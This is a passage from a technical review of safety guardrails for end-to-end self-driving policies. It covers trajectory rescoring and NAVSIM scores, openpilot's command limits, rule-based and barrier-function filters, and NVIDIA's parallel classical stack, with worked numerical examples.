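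PDM-Closed rescores the candidates and then applies a filter. To rescore them, it assumes other road users will keep their current speed and direction, and simulates each candidate for four seconds, including the small errors the car makes in following a plan. It selects the candidate with the highest score. If that candidate would collide within two seconds, the filter rejects it and the car makes an emergency stop.

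All 15 candidates are simple, but comparing them raised the score substantially. On 1,118 scenarios with traffic that reacted to the car, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100, a single IDM plan scored 77, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72. PDM-Closed's score fell to 89 without the sideways offsets, to 88 with a single target speed, and to 86 without the forecast.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The simulator supplied a perfect scene description, and PDM-Closed ranks its candidates by a close copy of the benchmark's score. The reactive traffic also uses IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this may give an unfair advantage to planners based on the same formula. PDM-Closed also cannot change lanes, so it cannot get around a blocked one.

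The competition version added a network that adjusted the selected plan to look more like human driving after the checker had approved it. When this network could change the whole plan, the driving score fell from 92 to 58. When it could change only the part beyond two seconds, which the simulated controller does not use, the score stayed at 92. A guardrail should therefore check the final version of a trajectory, after any smoothing or learned refinement.

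### The NAVSIM score

*NAVSIM* (2024) turned PDM's selection score into a benchmark for policies that drive from sensor data. A policy receives a real recording and outputs one four-second trajectory. The benchmark simulates the car following it while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the PDM score:

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

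*S2Planner* (2026) gives the same formula for the current release of version 1. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the terms as follows:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a road user and is at fault, 0.5 if it hits one static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
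- EP (ego progress) compares the distance covered along the route with what PDM-Closed could safely achieve, and runs from 0 to 1.
- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision, assuming that it keeps its current speed and direction, and 0 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within set limits, and 0 otherwise.

A zero in either of the first two terms makes the whole score zero, while a high value in one of the other three can offset a low value in another. *AutoAgent0*'s verifier works the same way, but it adds a multiplier for pedestrians and replaces comfort with lane position.

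#### Scoring three candidates by hand

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 12 m behind a van that moves at a steady 5 m/s. In four seconds the van covers 20 m. Suppose also that PDM-Closed could safely cover 30 m in that time. The policy proposes three trajectories in the same lane:

- The cautious one brakes at 2 m/s² and covers 24 m, so EP is 24/30 = 0.8. It never comes within 5 m of the van.
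- The fast but close one brakes at 1.05 m/s² and covers 31.6 m, so EP is capped at 1. It ends 0.4 m behind the van and is still closing at 0.8 m/s, which leaves 0.5 seconds to a collision. TTC is therefore 0.
- The colliding one holds 10 m/s and hits the van after 2.4 seconds, so NC is 0.

| Candidate | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917 |
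| Fast but close | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.583 |
| Colliding | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The ranking is sensible here, but a fourth plan could brake at 5 m/s² and stop after 10 m. Its EP would be 0.33 and it would fail the comfort limit, so it would score (1.67 + 5 + 0)/12 = 0.556. A rescorer would choose the fast but close plan over this one and end up 0.4 m behind the van. A plan that hits a traffic cone but is otherwise perfect also scores higher (0.5) than an uncomfortable plan that stays safe but makes no progress (0.417).

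These trade-offs may be acceptable in a benchmark that averages thousands of scenes, but a guardrail selects one trajectory at a time. A designer who considers a 0.4 m gap unacceptable should make time to collision a multiplier or a separate filter rather than rely on a larger weight in the sum.

#### The extended score

Version 2 of the benchmark adds rules that the original score omits. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define the extended score, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes out, apart from one adjustment described below, as

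$$\mathrm{EPDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\cdot\mathrm{DAC}\cdot\mathrm{DDC}\cdot\mathrm{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{LK}+2\,\mathrm{HC}+2\,\mathrm{EC}}{16}$$

DDC penalises driving into oncoming traffic, TLC covers traffic lights, and LK covers lane keeping. HC measures comfort, taking the car's recent motion into account, and EC measures how much the plan has changed since the previous one.

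If the three original candidates pass all the added checks, they score 0.94, 0.69 and 0. The emergency stop now loses points twice, because it is uncomfortable and probably also differs sharply from the previous plan. It scores only (1.67 + 5 + 2)/16 = 0.54, which puts it further behind the fast but close plan than before. The extended score therefore covers more traffic rules but is no better as a rule for emergencies.

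The adjustment is a "human filter", which ignores a violation if the human driver in the recording committed the same one. This avoids penalising a car for briefly crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle. A guardrail on the road has no human recording to compare against, so it needs its own rule for such exceptions.

The human filter can also hide errors in the scoring software. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a "blind" planner, which drove straight ahead with no information about other road users. With one set of software versions, it scored 79.6 over 12,146 scenes, while replaying the human's driving scored 74.0. A numerical fault in the simulator sent simulated cars kilometres off the road, including the one following the human's path. Because the human reference had also failed, the filter did not penalize the planner's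 failures. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty step, the human scored 88.9 and the blind planner 13.3. Running a blind planner through a scorer is an easy test that any guardrail team could adopt.

Published scores need careful reading for other reasons too. *DriveFuture* (2026) distinguishes results from before and after a correction to the human filter. *S2Planner* cautions against rebuilding a planner's overall score from its average subscores. For example, a planner tested on two scenes might collide once and leave the road once. If both happen in the same scene, its average score can be as high as 0.5, but if they happen in different scenes, it is zero. The average subscores for collisions (NC) and staying on the road (DAC) are the same in both cases.

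### Planners that learn to score

Scoring a trajectory with rules requires a description of the scene, but a network can learn to predict the scores directly from sensor data. During training, developers compute the rule-based score for many trajectories, using the recorded positions of other road users, and the network learns to predict each subscore. In the car, it ranks candidates by its predictions, without applying the rules. Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 NAVSIM competition, works this way.

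More recent planners build on this approach. *Driving on Registers* (2026) scores candidates from camera images and combines its predictions in the same form as the NAVSIM score. When trained with additional data, it scored 94.6 on version 1 of the benchmark, compared with 94.8 for the human driver and 89.1 for PDM-Closed, even though PDM-Closed received the true scene. GTRS, a trajectory scorer from 2025, evaluates a large fixed set of trajectories and a smaller set generated for the scene.

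A high score shows that a planner has learned to choose well by the benchmark's standards. It is weaker evidence that a learned scorer can replace a rule check, because developers trained the network on the same score they used to test it. *Driving on Registers* and PDM-Closed also choose from different candidates, so the 5.5-point difference between them does not measure scorer quality alone.

*AutoAgent0* offers a more direct comparison because it tested SparseDriveV2 with and without rules. SparseDriveV2 already ranks its candidates with a learned scorer, but rule checks and a braking fallback still prevented most of its collisions. The checker used additional sensors, which may explain part of that improvement. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) reduced zero-score cases on NAVSIM from 653 to 340, but it combined rule-based rescoring with changes to training. The evidence so far suggests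 that rules catch errors that learned scoring misses, but it doesn't show how much the rules contribute on their own.

A rule scores a probable collision as 0 or 1, whereas a learned scorer usually predicts something in between. In the van example, suppose the scorer gives the colliding plan an NC of 0.93 and full marks for everything else. The plan scores 0.93, slightly more than the cautious plan's 0.917. If NC is read as a probability, choosing the colliding plan means accepting a 7% risk of collision in exchange for more progress. *Driving on Registers* describes a failure on any one of its multiplicative terms as making the score zero, but this happens only if the network predicts zero for that term. A separate threshold, such as rejecting any plan with a predicted NC below 0.99, would come closer to a veto.

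### How candidate selection fails

#### No candidate is safe

A rescorer always selects a trajectory, even if every candidate collides. When all the candidates score zero, the choice is arbitrary. Adding more candidates from the same policy may not help, because if the policy has missed an obstacle, the new candidates can all collide with it too.

PDM-Closed handles this with its two-second emergency stop, which works only up to a certain speed. At speed $v$, a stationary obstacle two seconds away is $2v$ metres ahead, and a car braking at $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop, so it can stop in time only if $v\le 4a$. With moderate braking of 4 m/s², and ignoring any delay, the limit is 16 m/s (58 km/h). This is enough for most city streets, but on a motorway the check would have to cover more than two seconds or the car would have to brake harder.

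More varied candidates also help. *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (2026) uses a generative model to adapt candidates to the scene. However, a guardrail should not depend on the policy to supply a safe candidate. The checker can add its own candidates, including a stop and the last plan it verified, and reject the whole set if none passes.

#### Other drivers react, or do not

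The score depends on what the simulation assumes other drivers will do. In Dauner and colleagues' nuPlan tests, the same replay of a human's recorded driving scored 94 when other vehicles also repeated their recorded movements, but 80 when simulated drivers reacted to the car.

Suppose the policy proposes a merge that would put the car 6 m ahead of a vehicle travelling 2 m/s faster. If that vehicle holds its speed, it will hit the car in three seconds, so a checker that assumes other drivers won't react rejects the merge. In dense traffic, such a checker may reject every merge. But a checker that assumes other drivers will always make room can approve a reckless cut-in.

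One solution is to calculate how hard the other driver would have to brake. Here the required braking is $2^2/(2\times 6)\approx 0.33$ m/s², which is barely noticeable. A rule could accept merges that don't make anyone else brake at more than, say, 1 m/s², with an allowance for reaction time.

Changing the simulated traffic does not fully solve the problem. Cao and colleagues made other vehicles react in version 2 of NAVSIM, but pedestrians still follow their recorded paths. Dauner and colleagues describe IDM traffic as unrealistically passive. The NAVSIM score also leaves out many collisions in which the car is hit from behind, because it counts only those where the car is at fault. A guardrail using the same rule would not penalize braking hard in front of a close follower.

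#### The plan keeps changing

Suppose a box is in the road, and passing it on the left scores 0.80 while passing it on the right scores 0.79. A small change in the box's estimated position can reverse the ranking. If this happens several times a second, the car steers a little each way and continues towards the box.

The EC term in the extended score discourages this. Autoware's *EPDMS Metrics* compares the current plan with the previous one over the period that both cover. For each signal, such as acceleration or yaw rate (how fast the car turns), it calculates the root-mean-square difference:

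$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(x_n^{\text{new}}-x_n^{\text{old}}\big)^2}$$

EC is 1 only if every difference stays within its limit, which is 0.1 rad/s for yaw rate. Failing lowers the score by 2/16 = 0.125, so an abruptly different plan must be better by at least that much to be chosen. This would settle the choice between plans scoring 0.80 and 0.79. It would still allow a necessary change, because a plan that is about to collide scores zero.

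EC compares how the car moves but does not check which side of an obstacle it passes. At 10 m/s, shifting 1 m sideways over four seconds requires a yaw rate of only about 0.04 rad/s, so plans to shift 1 m left and 1 m right would stay within the yaw-rate limit. A more direct safeguard would record the chosen side and require a clear advantage before switching.

#### The scorer misses what the policy missed

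A learned scorer often shares the policy's image features. If those features don't represent the van in the worked example, the scorer will predict no collision for the plan that holds 10 m/s. That plan then receives full marks for safety, progress and comfort, and scores 1.0. The cautious plan still scores 0.917, so the rescorer selects the plan that hits the van.

Failing to detect an obstacle, such as a van, does more harm with rescoring than with filtering. Either method would let through a plan that drives into the obstacle, but rescoring can also promote that plan above a safer one that the policy ranked higher, because driving through the obstacle usually makes the most progress.

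A learned scorer can also inherit gaps in the rules it trained on. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) reports that the original NAVSIM rules did not cover enough of driving and could lead to unsafe behavior, so it adds terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and another aspect of comfort. Extra rules in the training score don't help with obstacles the network fails to detect, so the final filter still needs its own scene description.

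## Correcting the final steering, throttle and brake command

A controller converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake values many times a second. A guardrail on these values can also catch the controller's mistakes, and it works even if the policy outputs no trajectory.

### openpilot's fixed limits

The simplest guardrails of this type apply the same limits whatever is on the road. The best-documented example is openpilot, comma.ai's open-source software that steers ordinary cars and controls their speed at Level 2. According to the release notes *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai now trains its neural network policy entirely in a learned simulator. The policy's commands reach the car through panda, a separate microcontroller that runs the safety code.

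comma.ai's *Safety* page sets two main requirements. The driver must be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react.

For the first requirement, the microcontroller keeps a state called "controls_allowed", which allows or blocks a subset of the messages to the car, according to *opendbc*, the repository that holds the safety code. comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* says that pressing the brake always cancels control. Pressing the accelerator also cancels it in the standard software, although newer versions make this a setting.

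The second requirement needs numbers, and these vary somewhat between car models and software versions. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, give panda's limits for openpilot 0.9.7 as 2 m/s² of acceleration and 3.5 m/s² of braking. For steering, comma.ai follows two international standards, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, and calculates that the car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move 1 m sideways. If the sideways acceleration is constant, that corresponds to

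$$a=\frac{2y}{t^2}=\frac{2\times 1}{0.9^2}\approx 2.5\ \text{m/s}^2$$

A fixed limit on the steering angle would not achieve this, because the same angle produces four times the sideways acceleration at twice the speed. With sideways acceleration capped at 2.5 m/s², the tightest curve allowed has a radius of 10 m at 5 m/s and 360 m at 30 m/s. In 2025, *openpilot 0.9.9* introduced a steering check for Tesla cars that keeps the limits on sideways acceleration and jerk consistent at all speeds, and comma.ai planned to extend it to other cars that accept steering-angle commands.

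Safety code that only compares numbers with thresholds is simple enough to test far more thoroughly than a neural network, and the tests can concentrate on values close to each threshold. comma.ai runs unit tests for every supported car variant and requires them to cover every line of the safety code. It also uses mutation testing, which introduces deliberate errors into the code to see whether the tests catch them.

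#### Crashes that fixed limits allow

These limits stop the policy from jerking the wheel or braking violently for no reason, but a car can stay within them while driving at constant speed into a stopped lorry, running a red light or drifting slowly off the road.

Even at the steering limit, the driver has little time. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side, and at a sideways acceleration of 2.5 m/s² it reaches the line in about 0.8 seconds. Chen and colleagues assume an average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds in their simulations, by which time the car would have moved more than 7 m sideways. The limit therefore helps a driver who is already alert and holding the wheel, which is why comma.ai also requires driver monitoring. In a Level 4 car, slowing the mistake is useful only if another system can correct it.

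A car can drive badly even when its commands stay within the limits. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), general-purpose vision-language models drove a Toyota Corolla on a 127 m course marked with cones, choosing steering, speed and duration. The only automatic limits on these commands were a speed ceiling of 3.5 m/s and openpilot's own limits, though a safety driver could brake. Only one of 11 attempts finished the course, and eight failed at the first turn. The models misread which side of the cones the lane was on, or acted on images that were out of date.

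Their experience also suggests that a guardrail should correct a bad command rather than reject it. An early version of their software rejected infeasible commands, so the car stood still or kept following the old command while the model tried again. The final version reduces most excessive commands to the nearest permitted value and brakes if a command expires before a new one arrives.

Fixed limits can also lengthen an emergency stop. From 50 mph (22.4 m/s), a car needs about 71 m to stop when braking at 3.5 m/s², but only 31 m at 8 m/s². An emergency brake must therefore be able to bypass the limit. openpilot leaves the built-in emergency brake active on Teslas, but Chen and colleagues note that some vehicles switch theirs off when a driver-assistance system is running.

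### Safety cages

Engineers have long used the term "safety cage" for simple software limits around a controller they cannot verify. Early cages for neural driving controllers typically used very little information about the scene, such as the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap was closing. They braked when too few seconds separated the car from the vehicle ahead.

The emergency brake that Chen and colleagues simulate works in much the same way. It divides the gap by the closing speed to get the time to collision, then compares that with thresholds that rise with the car's speed $v$. It applies 90% braking below $v/3.8$ seconds, 95% below $v/5.8$ and full braking below $v/9.8$. At 20 m/s, it starts braking 5.3 seconds before a collision and reaches full force at 2.0 seconds. Chen and colleagues stress that it is important to give this brake its own sensors.

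A cage of this kind has no rule for red lights or for pedestrians about to cross. If it only monitors a fixed area in front of the car, it can also brake needlessly for a car parked on the outside of a bend. Adding such rules requires the policy's intended path and a fuller description of the scene.

### The neuro-symbolic guard

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) combine these inputs in a guardrail that needs no training of its own. "Neuro-symbolic" here means that explicit rules act on the outputs of a neural network. They tested the guardrail on TransFuser v6, which uses cameras, lidar and radar and belongs to the same family of policies as TransFuser++.

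The guard uses four inputs: the policy's list of detected objects, its labelled overhead map of the scene, the radar measurements, and the waypoints the policy plans to follow. It represents each command as two numbers. The first, $u$, runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle), and the second, $s$, is the steering. Five rules then limit these numbers:

- Collision: if an obstacle lies in a corridor around the planned path, the rule blocks the throttle unless the obstacle is clearly pulling away. It adds braking when the gap falls below a stopping distance based on RSS.
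- Speed limit: the rule reduces throttle and, if necessary, brakes gently.
- Red light: the rule slows the car to a stop before the line.
- Pedestrian: the rule makes the car yield to anyone in or about to enter the crossing area ahead.
- Steering: the permitted steering shrinks with the square of the speed, down to a fixed minimum, so that the car does not lose grip in a fast turn.

The guard checks the planned path, so it does not brake for parked cars beside that path. The corridor it checks narrows when the waypoints show the policy steering around an obstacle, so that the guard does not block the manoeuvre indefinitely.

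#### A red light 20 m ahead

For a red light at distance $d$, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop, and turns it into a limit on $u$:

$$v_{\text{stop}}=\sqrt{2\,a_{\text{brake}}\,d}\qquad\qquad g_{\text{red}}=\frac{v_{\text{stop}}-v}{v_{\text{comfort}}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, and the constant $v_{\text{comfort}}$ converts a speed difference into a throttle or brake value, which the guard limits to between −1 and 1. With 20 m to go and braking of 5 m/s², $v_{\text{stop}}=\sqrt{200}\approx 14.1$ m/s.

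Suppose $v_{\text{comfort}}$ is 5 m/s. At 10 m/s the limit is 0.83, so the policy can still use most of the throttle. At 16 m/s the limit is −0.37, so the car must apply at least 37% braking.

At exactly 14.1 m/s the limit is zero. The guard then cuts the throttle but does not brake, although the car needs to start braking at 5 m/s² immediately to stop in time. After 0.1 seconds of coasting, the light is 18.6 m away and the highest safe speed has dropped to 13.6 m/s. The formula produces a braking command only then, and the braking is gentle at first. The guard measures $d$ to a point short of the stop line, and this buffer has to make up for the delay. The formula therefore guarantees a stop only if the buffer is long enough and the brakes are strong enough.

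The car must also be able to brake as hard as the guard assumes. If openpilot's 3.5 m/s² braking limit were applied after this guard, the car could stop within 20 m only from speeds up to 11.8 m/s. A guard that assumed 5 m/s² would allow higher speeds, from which the car could not stop within that distance.

The red-light rule also depends on the network's confidence that the light is red. Lower confidence weakens the restriction, which avoids abrupt stops for false detections but may slow the car too little for a real red light.

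#### Finding the nearest allowed command

The limits from the five rules define a set $\mathcal{C}$ of allowed commands. If $x_0=(u_0,s_0)$ is the policy's command, the guard outputs the closest member of that set:

$$x^*=\underset{x\in\mathcal{C}}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2$$

This operation, called projection, is simple here because each rule limits only one of the two numbers. The guard takes the lowest of $u_0$ and the four speed-related limits, and separately reduces the steering if it is too large. If the policy in the example requests 60% throttle and slight steering at 16 m/s, the car brakes at 37% and keeps the requested steering. A safe command passes through unchanged, and engineers can trace every correction to the rule that caused it. But the guard cannot steer around an obstacle, because no rule can add steering the policy did not request.

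#### Results on Fail2Drive

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded policy three times on each Fail2Drive route, which gives 300 drives on familiar routes and 300 on altered ones:

| | Familiar routes, policy alone | Familiar routes, with guard | Altered routes, policy alone | Altered routes, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
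| Harmonic mean | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

On the altered routes, pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with static objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. Vehicle collisions fell from 4.7% to 3.3%, a difference of only about four drives. The guard's radar check also stopped the car at a wall painted to look like an open road.

The drawback was slower driving. Infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0% of routes, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. Fail2Drive's scoring does not penalise slow driving, so the success rate does not reflect a delay that a passenger or the driver behind would notice.

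Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that the driving score is unfair to guardrails because a stalled route can lower it as much as a collision. This criticism is reasonable and explains why the driving score barely changed while the success rate rose by 10.6 points. But needless interventions also matter. On the older Bench2Drive routes, which the policy handles almost perfectly, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%, so about five times as many drives failed. Based only on success rates in these two tests, the guard would raise the overall success rate if more than about 28% of routes were unfamiliar. This calculation treats a timeout as equal to a collision, so it understates the safety benefit.

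The comparison is also not fully controlled, because the figures for the policy alone come from the public leaderboard, while those for the guarded policy come from the researchers' own runs with the same weights. Differences in hardware or simulator behavior could explain part of the change, particularly the one-point drop on familiar routes.

#### Relying on the policy's perception and plan

The guard's red-light and pedestrian rules use the policy's own detections, so they miss any red light or pedestrian that the policy fails to detect. The radar check is more independent, but it covers only the corridor around the planned path.

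That corridor also follows the planned path, so if the controller steers away from the plan, the collision rule may miss an obstacle on the path the car actually takes. This undermines a major reason for placing a guardrail after the controller. A stronger version would also check the path predicted from the car's current speed and steering.

For policies that do not produce all four inputs, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues suggest adding the missing outputs to the network without changing how it drives.

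The guard also cannot replace a bad route. In one test, the planner steered the car into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car because no permitted command would have let it continue safely. This avoided a collision but used up the remaining time. To finish the route, the car would have needed a new plan, such as one from AutoAgent0's recovery planner.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how much safety margin the car has left and limits how quickly the margin can shrink. If $h$ is the margin, with zero as the edge of the safe region, a filter that runs in discrete steps requires

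$$h(\text{next state})\ge(1-\kappa)\,h(\text{current state})$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest fraction of the margin that the car may use up in one step. The filter then picks the closest command to the policy's that meets this condition. It is the same kind of projection as in the neuro-symbolic guard, with a different way of setting the limits.

*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) tests such filters on adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead at a set distance. It defines the margin as $h=\text{gap}-3-1.5v$, so the car should stay behind the one in front by at least 3 m plus the distance it travels in 1.5 seconds. The filter acts every 0.1 seconds with $\kappa=0.2$.

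Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and closing on the vehicle ahead at 5 m/s. With a gap of 43 m, $h$ is 10 and may fall to 8 in the next step. At constant speed it would fall only to 9.5, so the filter leaves the command unchanged. With a gap of 34 m, $h$ is 1 and may fall only to 0.8. At constant speed it would fall to 0.5, so the car must brake at about 2 m/s². A rule that only required $h$ to stay above zero would still let the car accelerate at this point. The barrier function makes the car slow down earlier and more gradually.

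The filter's safety depends on the choice of $h$. At 20 m/s, this $h$ permits a gap of 33 m to a stationary vehicle. But the brakes in Zhou and colleagues' simulation can apply up to 6,000 N to a 1,500 kg car, which slows it at 4 m/s², so stopping from 20 m/s would take 50 m. A filter for general traffic needs a margin that includes closing speed and stopping distance, for the same reason that a Simplex switch needs recoverable states rather than merely safe ones.

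The filter also has to predict how the car will respond to a command. If the car is heavier than the filter's model assumes, or its brakes are weaker, the safety margin will shrink faster than predicted. A robust filter checks each command against several models of the car and accepts it only if it passes with all of them.

### Calibrating the margin

Zhou and colleagues propose measuring how wrong the predictions are and adding a matching safety margin. They leave the driving policy unchanged and calibrate the filter as follows:

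1. They compare the model's predicted next state with the actual next state in 500 recorded steps.
2. They sort the errors and take the 451st smallest, 0.092, as the margin. If future steps resemble the recorded ones, at least 90% of new errors should be no larger.
3. The filter accepts a command only if the predicted value of $h$ is above this margin for every car model it is considering.
4. An adaptive version updates the margin and drops poorly fitting models as the car drives.

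The 90% guarantee applies only to a single step, so at ten steps a second it allows an average of one larger-than-expected error every second. It also weakens if road conditions differ from those in the calibration data. A prediction error can change $h$ by up to 1.8 times its size, so a formal guarantee would require a margin of about 0.166, but the main versions of the filter use 0.092.

The researchers compared filters in 2,400 simulated drives of up to 50 seconds each, with 12 cruise-control policies. Some drives used a heavier car, a 3° slope or weaker actuators. A drive counted as safe if the car never broke the following-distance rule:

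| Filter | Safe drives |
|---|---|
| Barrier function, one car model | 74.4% |
| Calibrated, fixed margin | 88.9% |
| Calibrated, adaptive | 94.3% |
| Larger fixed margin (0.45) | 95.3% |
| Barrier function, eight car models | 99.0% |

None of the filters allowed a collision, so they differed in how well they prevented the car from following too closely. Calibration clearly improved on the single-model barrier function, but the eight-model version did better still. The main advantage of the adaptive filter was speed. In a separate test on matched hardware, it took 21.2% less time per step than the eight-model filter, but 161 of its 180 drives were safe, compared with 170 for the eight-model filter.

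Adapting the margin while driving may not be worth the added complexity. A fixed margin chosen on one set of drives kept 162 of 180 drives safe in another set, compared with 158 for the adaptive filter. This difference is too small to show which is better. All the filters received the exact gap, speeds and slope from the simulator. On a real road, an error in the measured gap would directly reduce the margin.

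## Running a complete classical stack in parallel: NVIDIA's design

DRIVE AV, the driving software that the chip company NVIDIA supplies to carmakers, runs an end-to-end policy and a complete classical stack side by side, and an arbitration step decides which controls the car. Unlike a filter on the final command, which can slow the car but cannot replan, the classical stack can supply a new plan when the policy's plan is bad.

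The first car with this design is the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In January 2026, NVIDIA expected the car's Level 2 city driving system, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, to reach US roads by the end of the year. Volvo and the ride-hailing company Bolt have since chosen NVIDIA's driving software too. Potter reported in October that none of NVIDIA's European projects was yet running as a full commercial service (*Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*).

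### What each stack does

The end-to-end stack does most of the driving, using sensor input and navigation directions. Ksenia Se, who interviewed NVIDIA's vice president of automotive, Ali Kani, for the newsletter Turing Post, reports that it breaks the sensor input into tokens (the units a neural network processes) and outputs a trajectory. NVIDIA's head of autonomous driving, Xinzhou Wu, argues that such a model handles speed bumps and lane changes less mechanically than hand-written software.

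NVIDIA's safety report describes the separate modules of the company's classical stack. A perception module builds a model of the surroundings, a planning module finds and scores a set of trajectories, and a control module carries out the best one. Although the stack is called classical, it uses neural networks. Perception combines conventional signal processing with deep learning, and the software ran more than 20 networks at once when NVIDIA wrote the report.

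NVIDIA calls its safety technology Halos, but uses the name in both a broad and a narrow sense. Since March 2025 it has covered chips, software, development tools and inspection services, but Se notes that in the interview it also meant just the classical guardrails beside the end-to-end model. In June 2026, NVIDIA described one layer of Halos as guardrails made of "deterministic, rule-based functions", including automatic emergency braking and the layer's own perception. Deterministic rules always give the same result for the same scene description, but that description can still be wrong.

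### How the car chooses between them

NVIDIA's executives have described the arbitration in three different ways.

At the CES electronics show on 5 January 2026, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang described a "policy and safety evaluator". When confidence is low, he said, "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system" (TechInformed, 2026). He did not specify whether the confidence comes from the end-to-end model itself or from a separate estimate.

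Sarah Tariq, who leads NVIDIA's driving software, gave a different account during a demonstration in San Francisco around the same time. According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed*, each stack produces a path and the car takes the safer and more comfortable one, which is usually the end-to-end model's.

In an interview in March 2026 or later, Kani gave the example of a right turn at a red light where a sign forbids it. The end-to-end model may find a gap and plan the turn, but the classical stack blocks it.

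These are different rules. Let $\tau_E$ be the end-to-end trajectory, $\tau_C$ the classical one and $s$ the scene description. Let $g$ be 1 for an acceptable plan, $S$ a score, $c$ the confidence and $\theta$ a threshold. Then

$$\tau_{\text{veto}}=\begin{cases}\tau_E & \text{if } g(\tau_E,s)=1\\ \tau_C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \tau_{\text{compare}}=\underset{\tau\in\{\tau_E,\tau_C\}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;S(\tau,s)\qquad \tau_{\text{conf}}=\begin{cases}\tau_E & \text{if } c\ge\theta\\ \tau_C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

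They can put different stacks in control of the same car:

| Situation | Veto | Comparison | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end model confidently plans an illegal turn | Classical | Depends on the penalty for breaking the law | End-to-end |
| Scene is unfamiliar, but the end-to-end plan is safe | End-to-end | Whichever scores higher | Classical |
| End-to-end plan is safe but jerky | End-to-end | Probably classical | End-to-end |
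| Both stacks miss an obstacle | End-to-end | Whichever scores higher | Depends on confidence |

Confidence alone would probably be a poor safeguard, because the uncertainty monitor did badly in *AutoAgent0*'s tests. Given Kani's example, NVIDIA probably doesn't rely on it alone. A comparison has the usual weakness of a weighted score, which is that comfort or progress can outweigh safety.

The three accounts could all describe parts of one system. The evaluator might reject plans that break a rule, score the rest, and count low confidence against the end-to-end plan. But NVIDIA has not disclosed the actual rule, the threshold, the scene description the evaluator uses, or how often the classical stack drives. Later descriptions are no more specific. In November 2026, NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* described pairing its driving model with "independent safety checks", which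 would fit a veto but could also fit the other rules.

Driving records do not settle the matter either. Hawkins reports in *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* that an NVIDIA executive said the system had a number of driver takeovers comparable to Tesla's. That number depends on the combined effect of both stacks, the arbitration between them, and the driver's patience.

### What the two stacks share

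Two stacks protect against more failures if they have little in common, but in the CLA they share a lot of hardware. TechRadar's *I took a ride in an Nvidia-powered autonomous Mercedes at GTC 2026* (2026) lists 10 cameras and five radars on a demonstration car, and Quartz also lists 12 ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound. The car has no lidar. RoboHorizon reports that both stacks run on a single Orin chip, so a failure of that chip would stop them both. At Level 2, the driver can take over when that happens.

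NVIDIA has not described any sensors reserved for one stack. A blocked camera could therefore affect both, although the radars would still work.

Perception is probably more separate. In a post about the CLA's crash-test rating, NVIDIA said the design provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. By August 2026, NVIDIA was describing the classical side as a "perception and planning stack" of its own. This suggests that the classical stack detects objects itself instead of using the end-to-end model's detections, so it could catch an obstacle the policy missed. NVIDIA has not disclosed whether the two stacks' networks share any layers, training recordings or labels. Sharing any of these could lead to a common-cause failure.

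The classical stack can also cause errors. If the evaluator relies on classical perception, which then detects an obstacle that isn't there, the car may reject a good end-to-end plan and brake unnecessarily. Se felt an occasional "ghost brake" and some hesitation on a ride through San Francisco, and lists ghost braking among the system's remaining problems. It is not known which stack caused the braking or hesitation.

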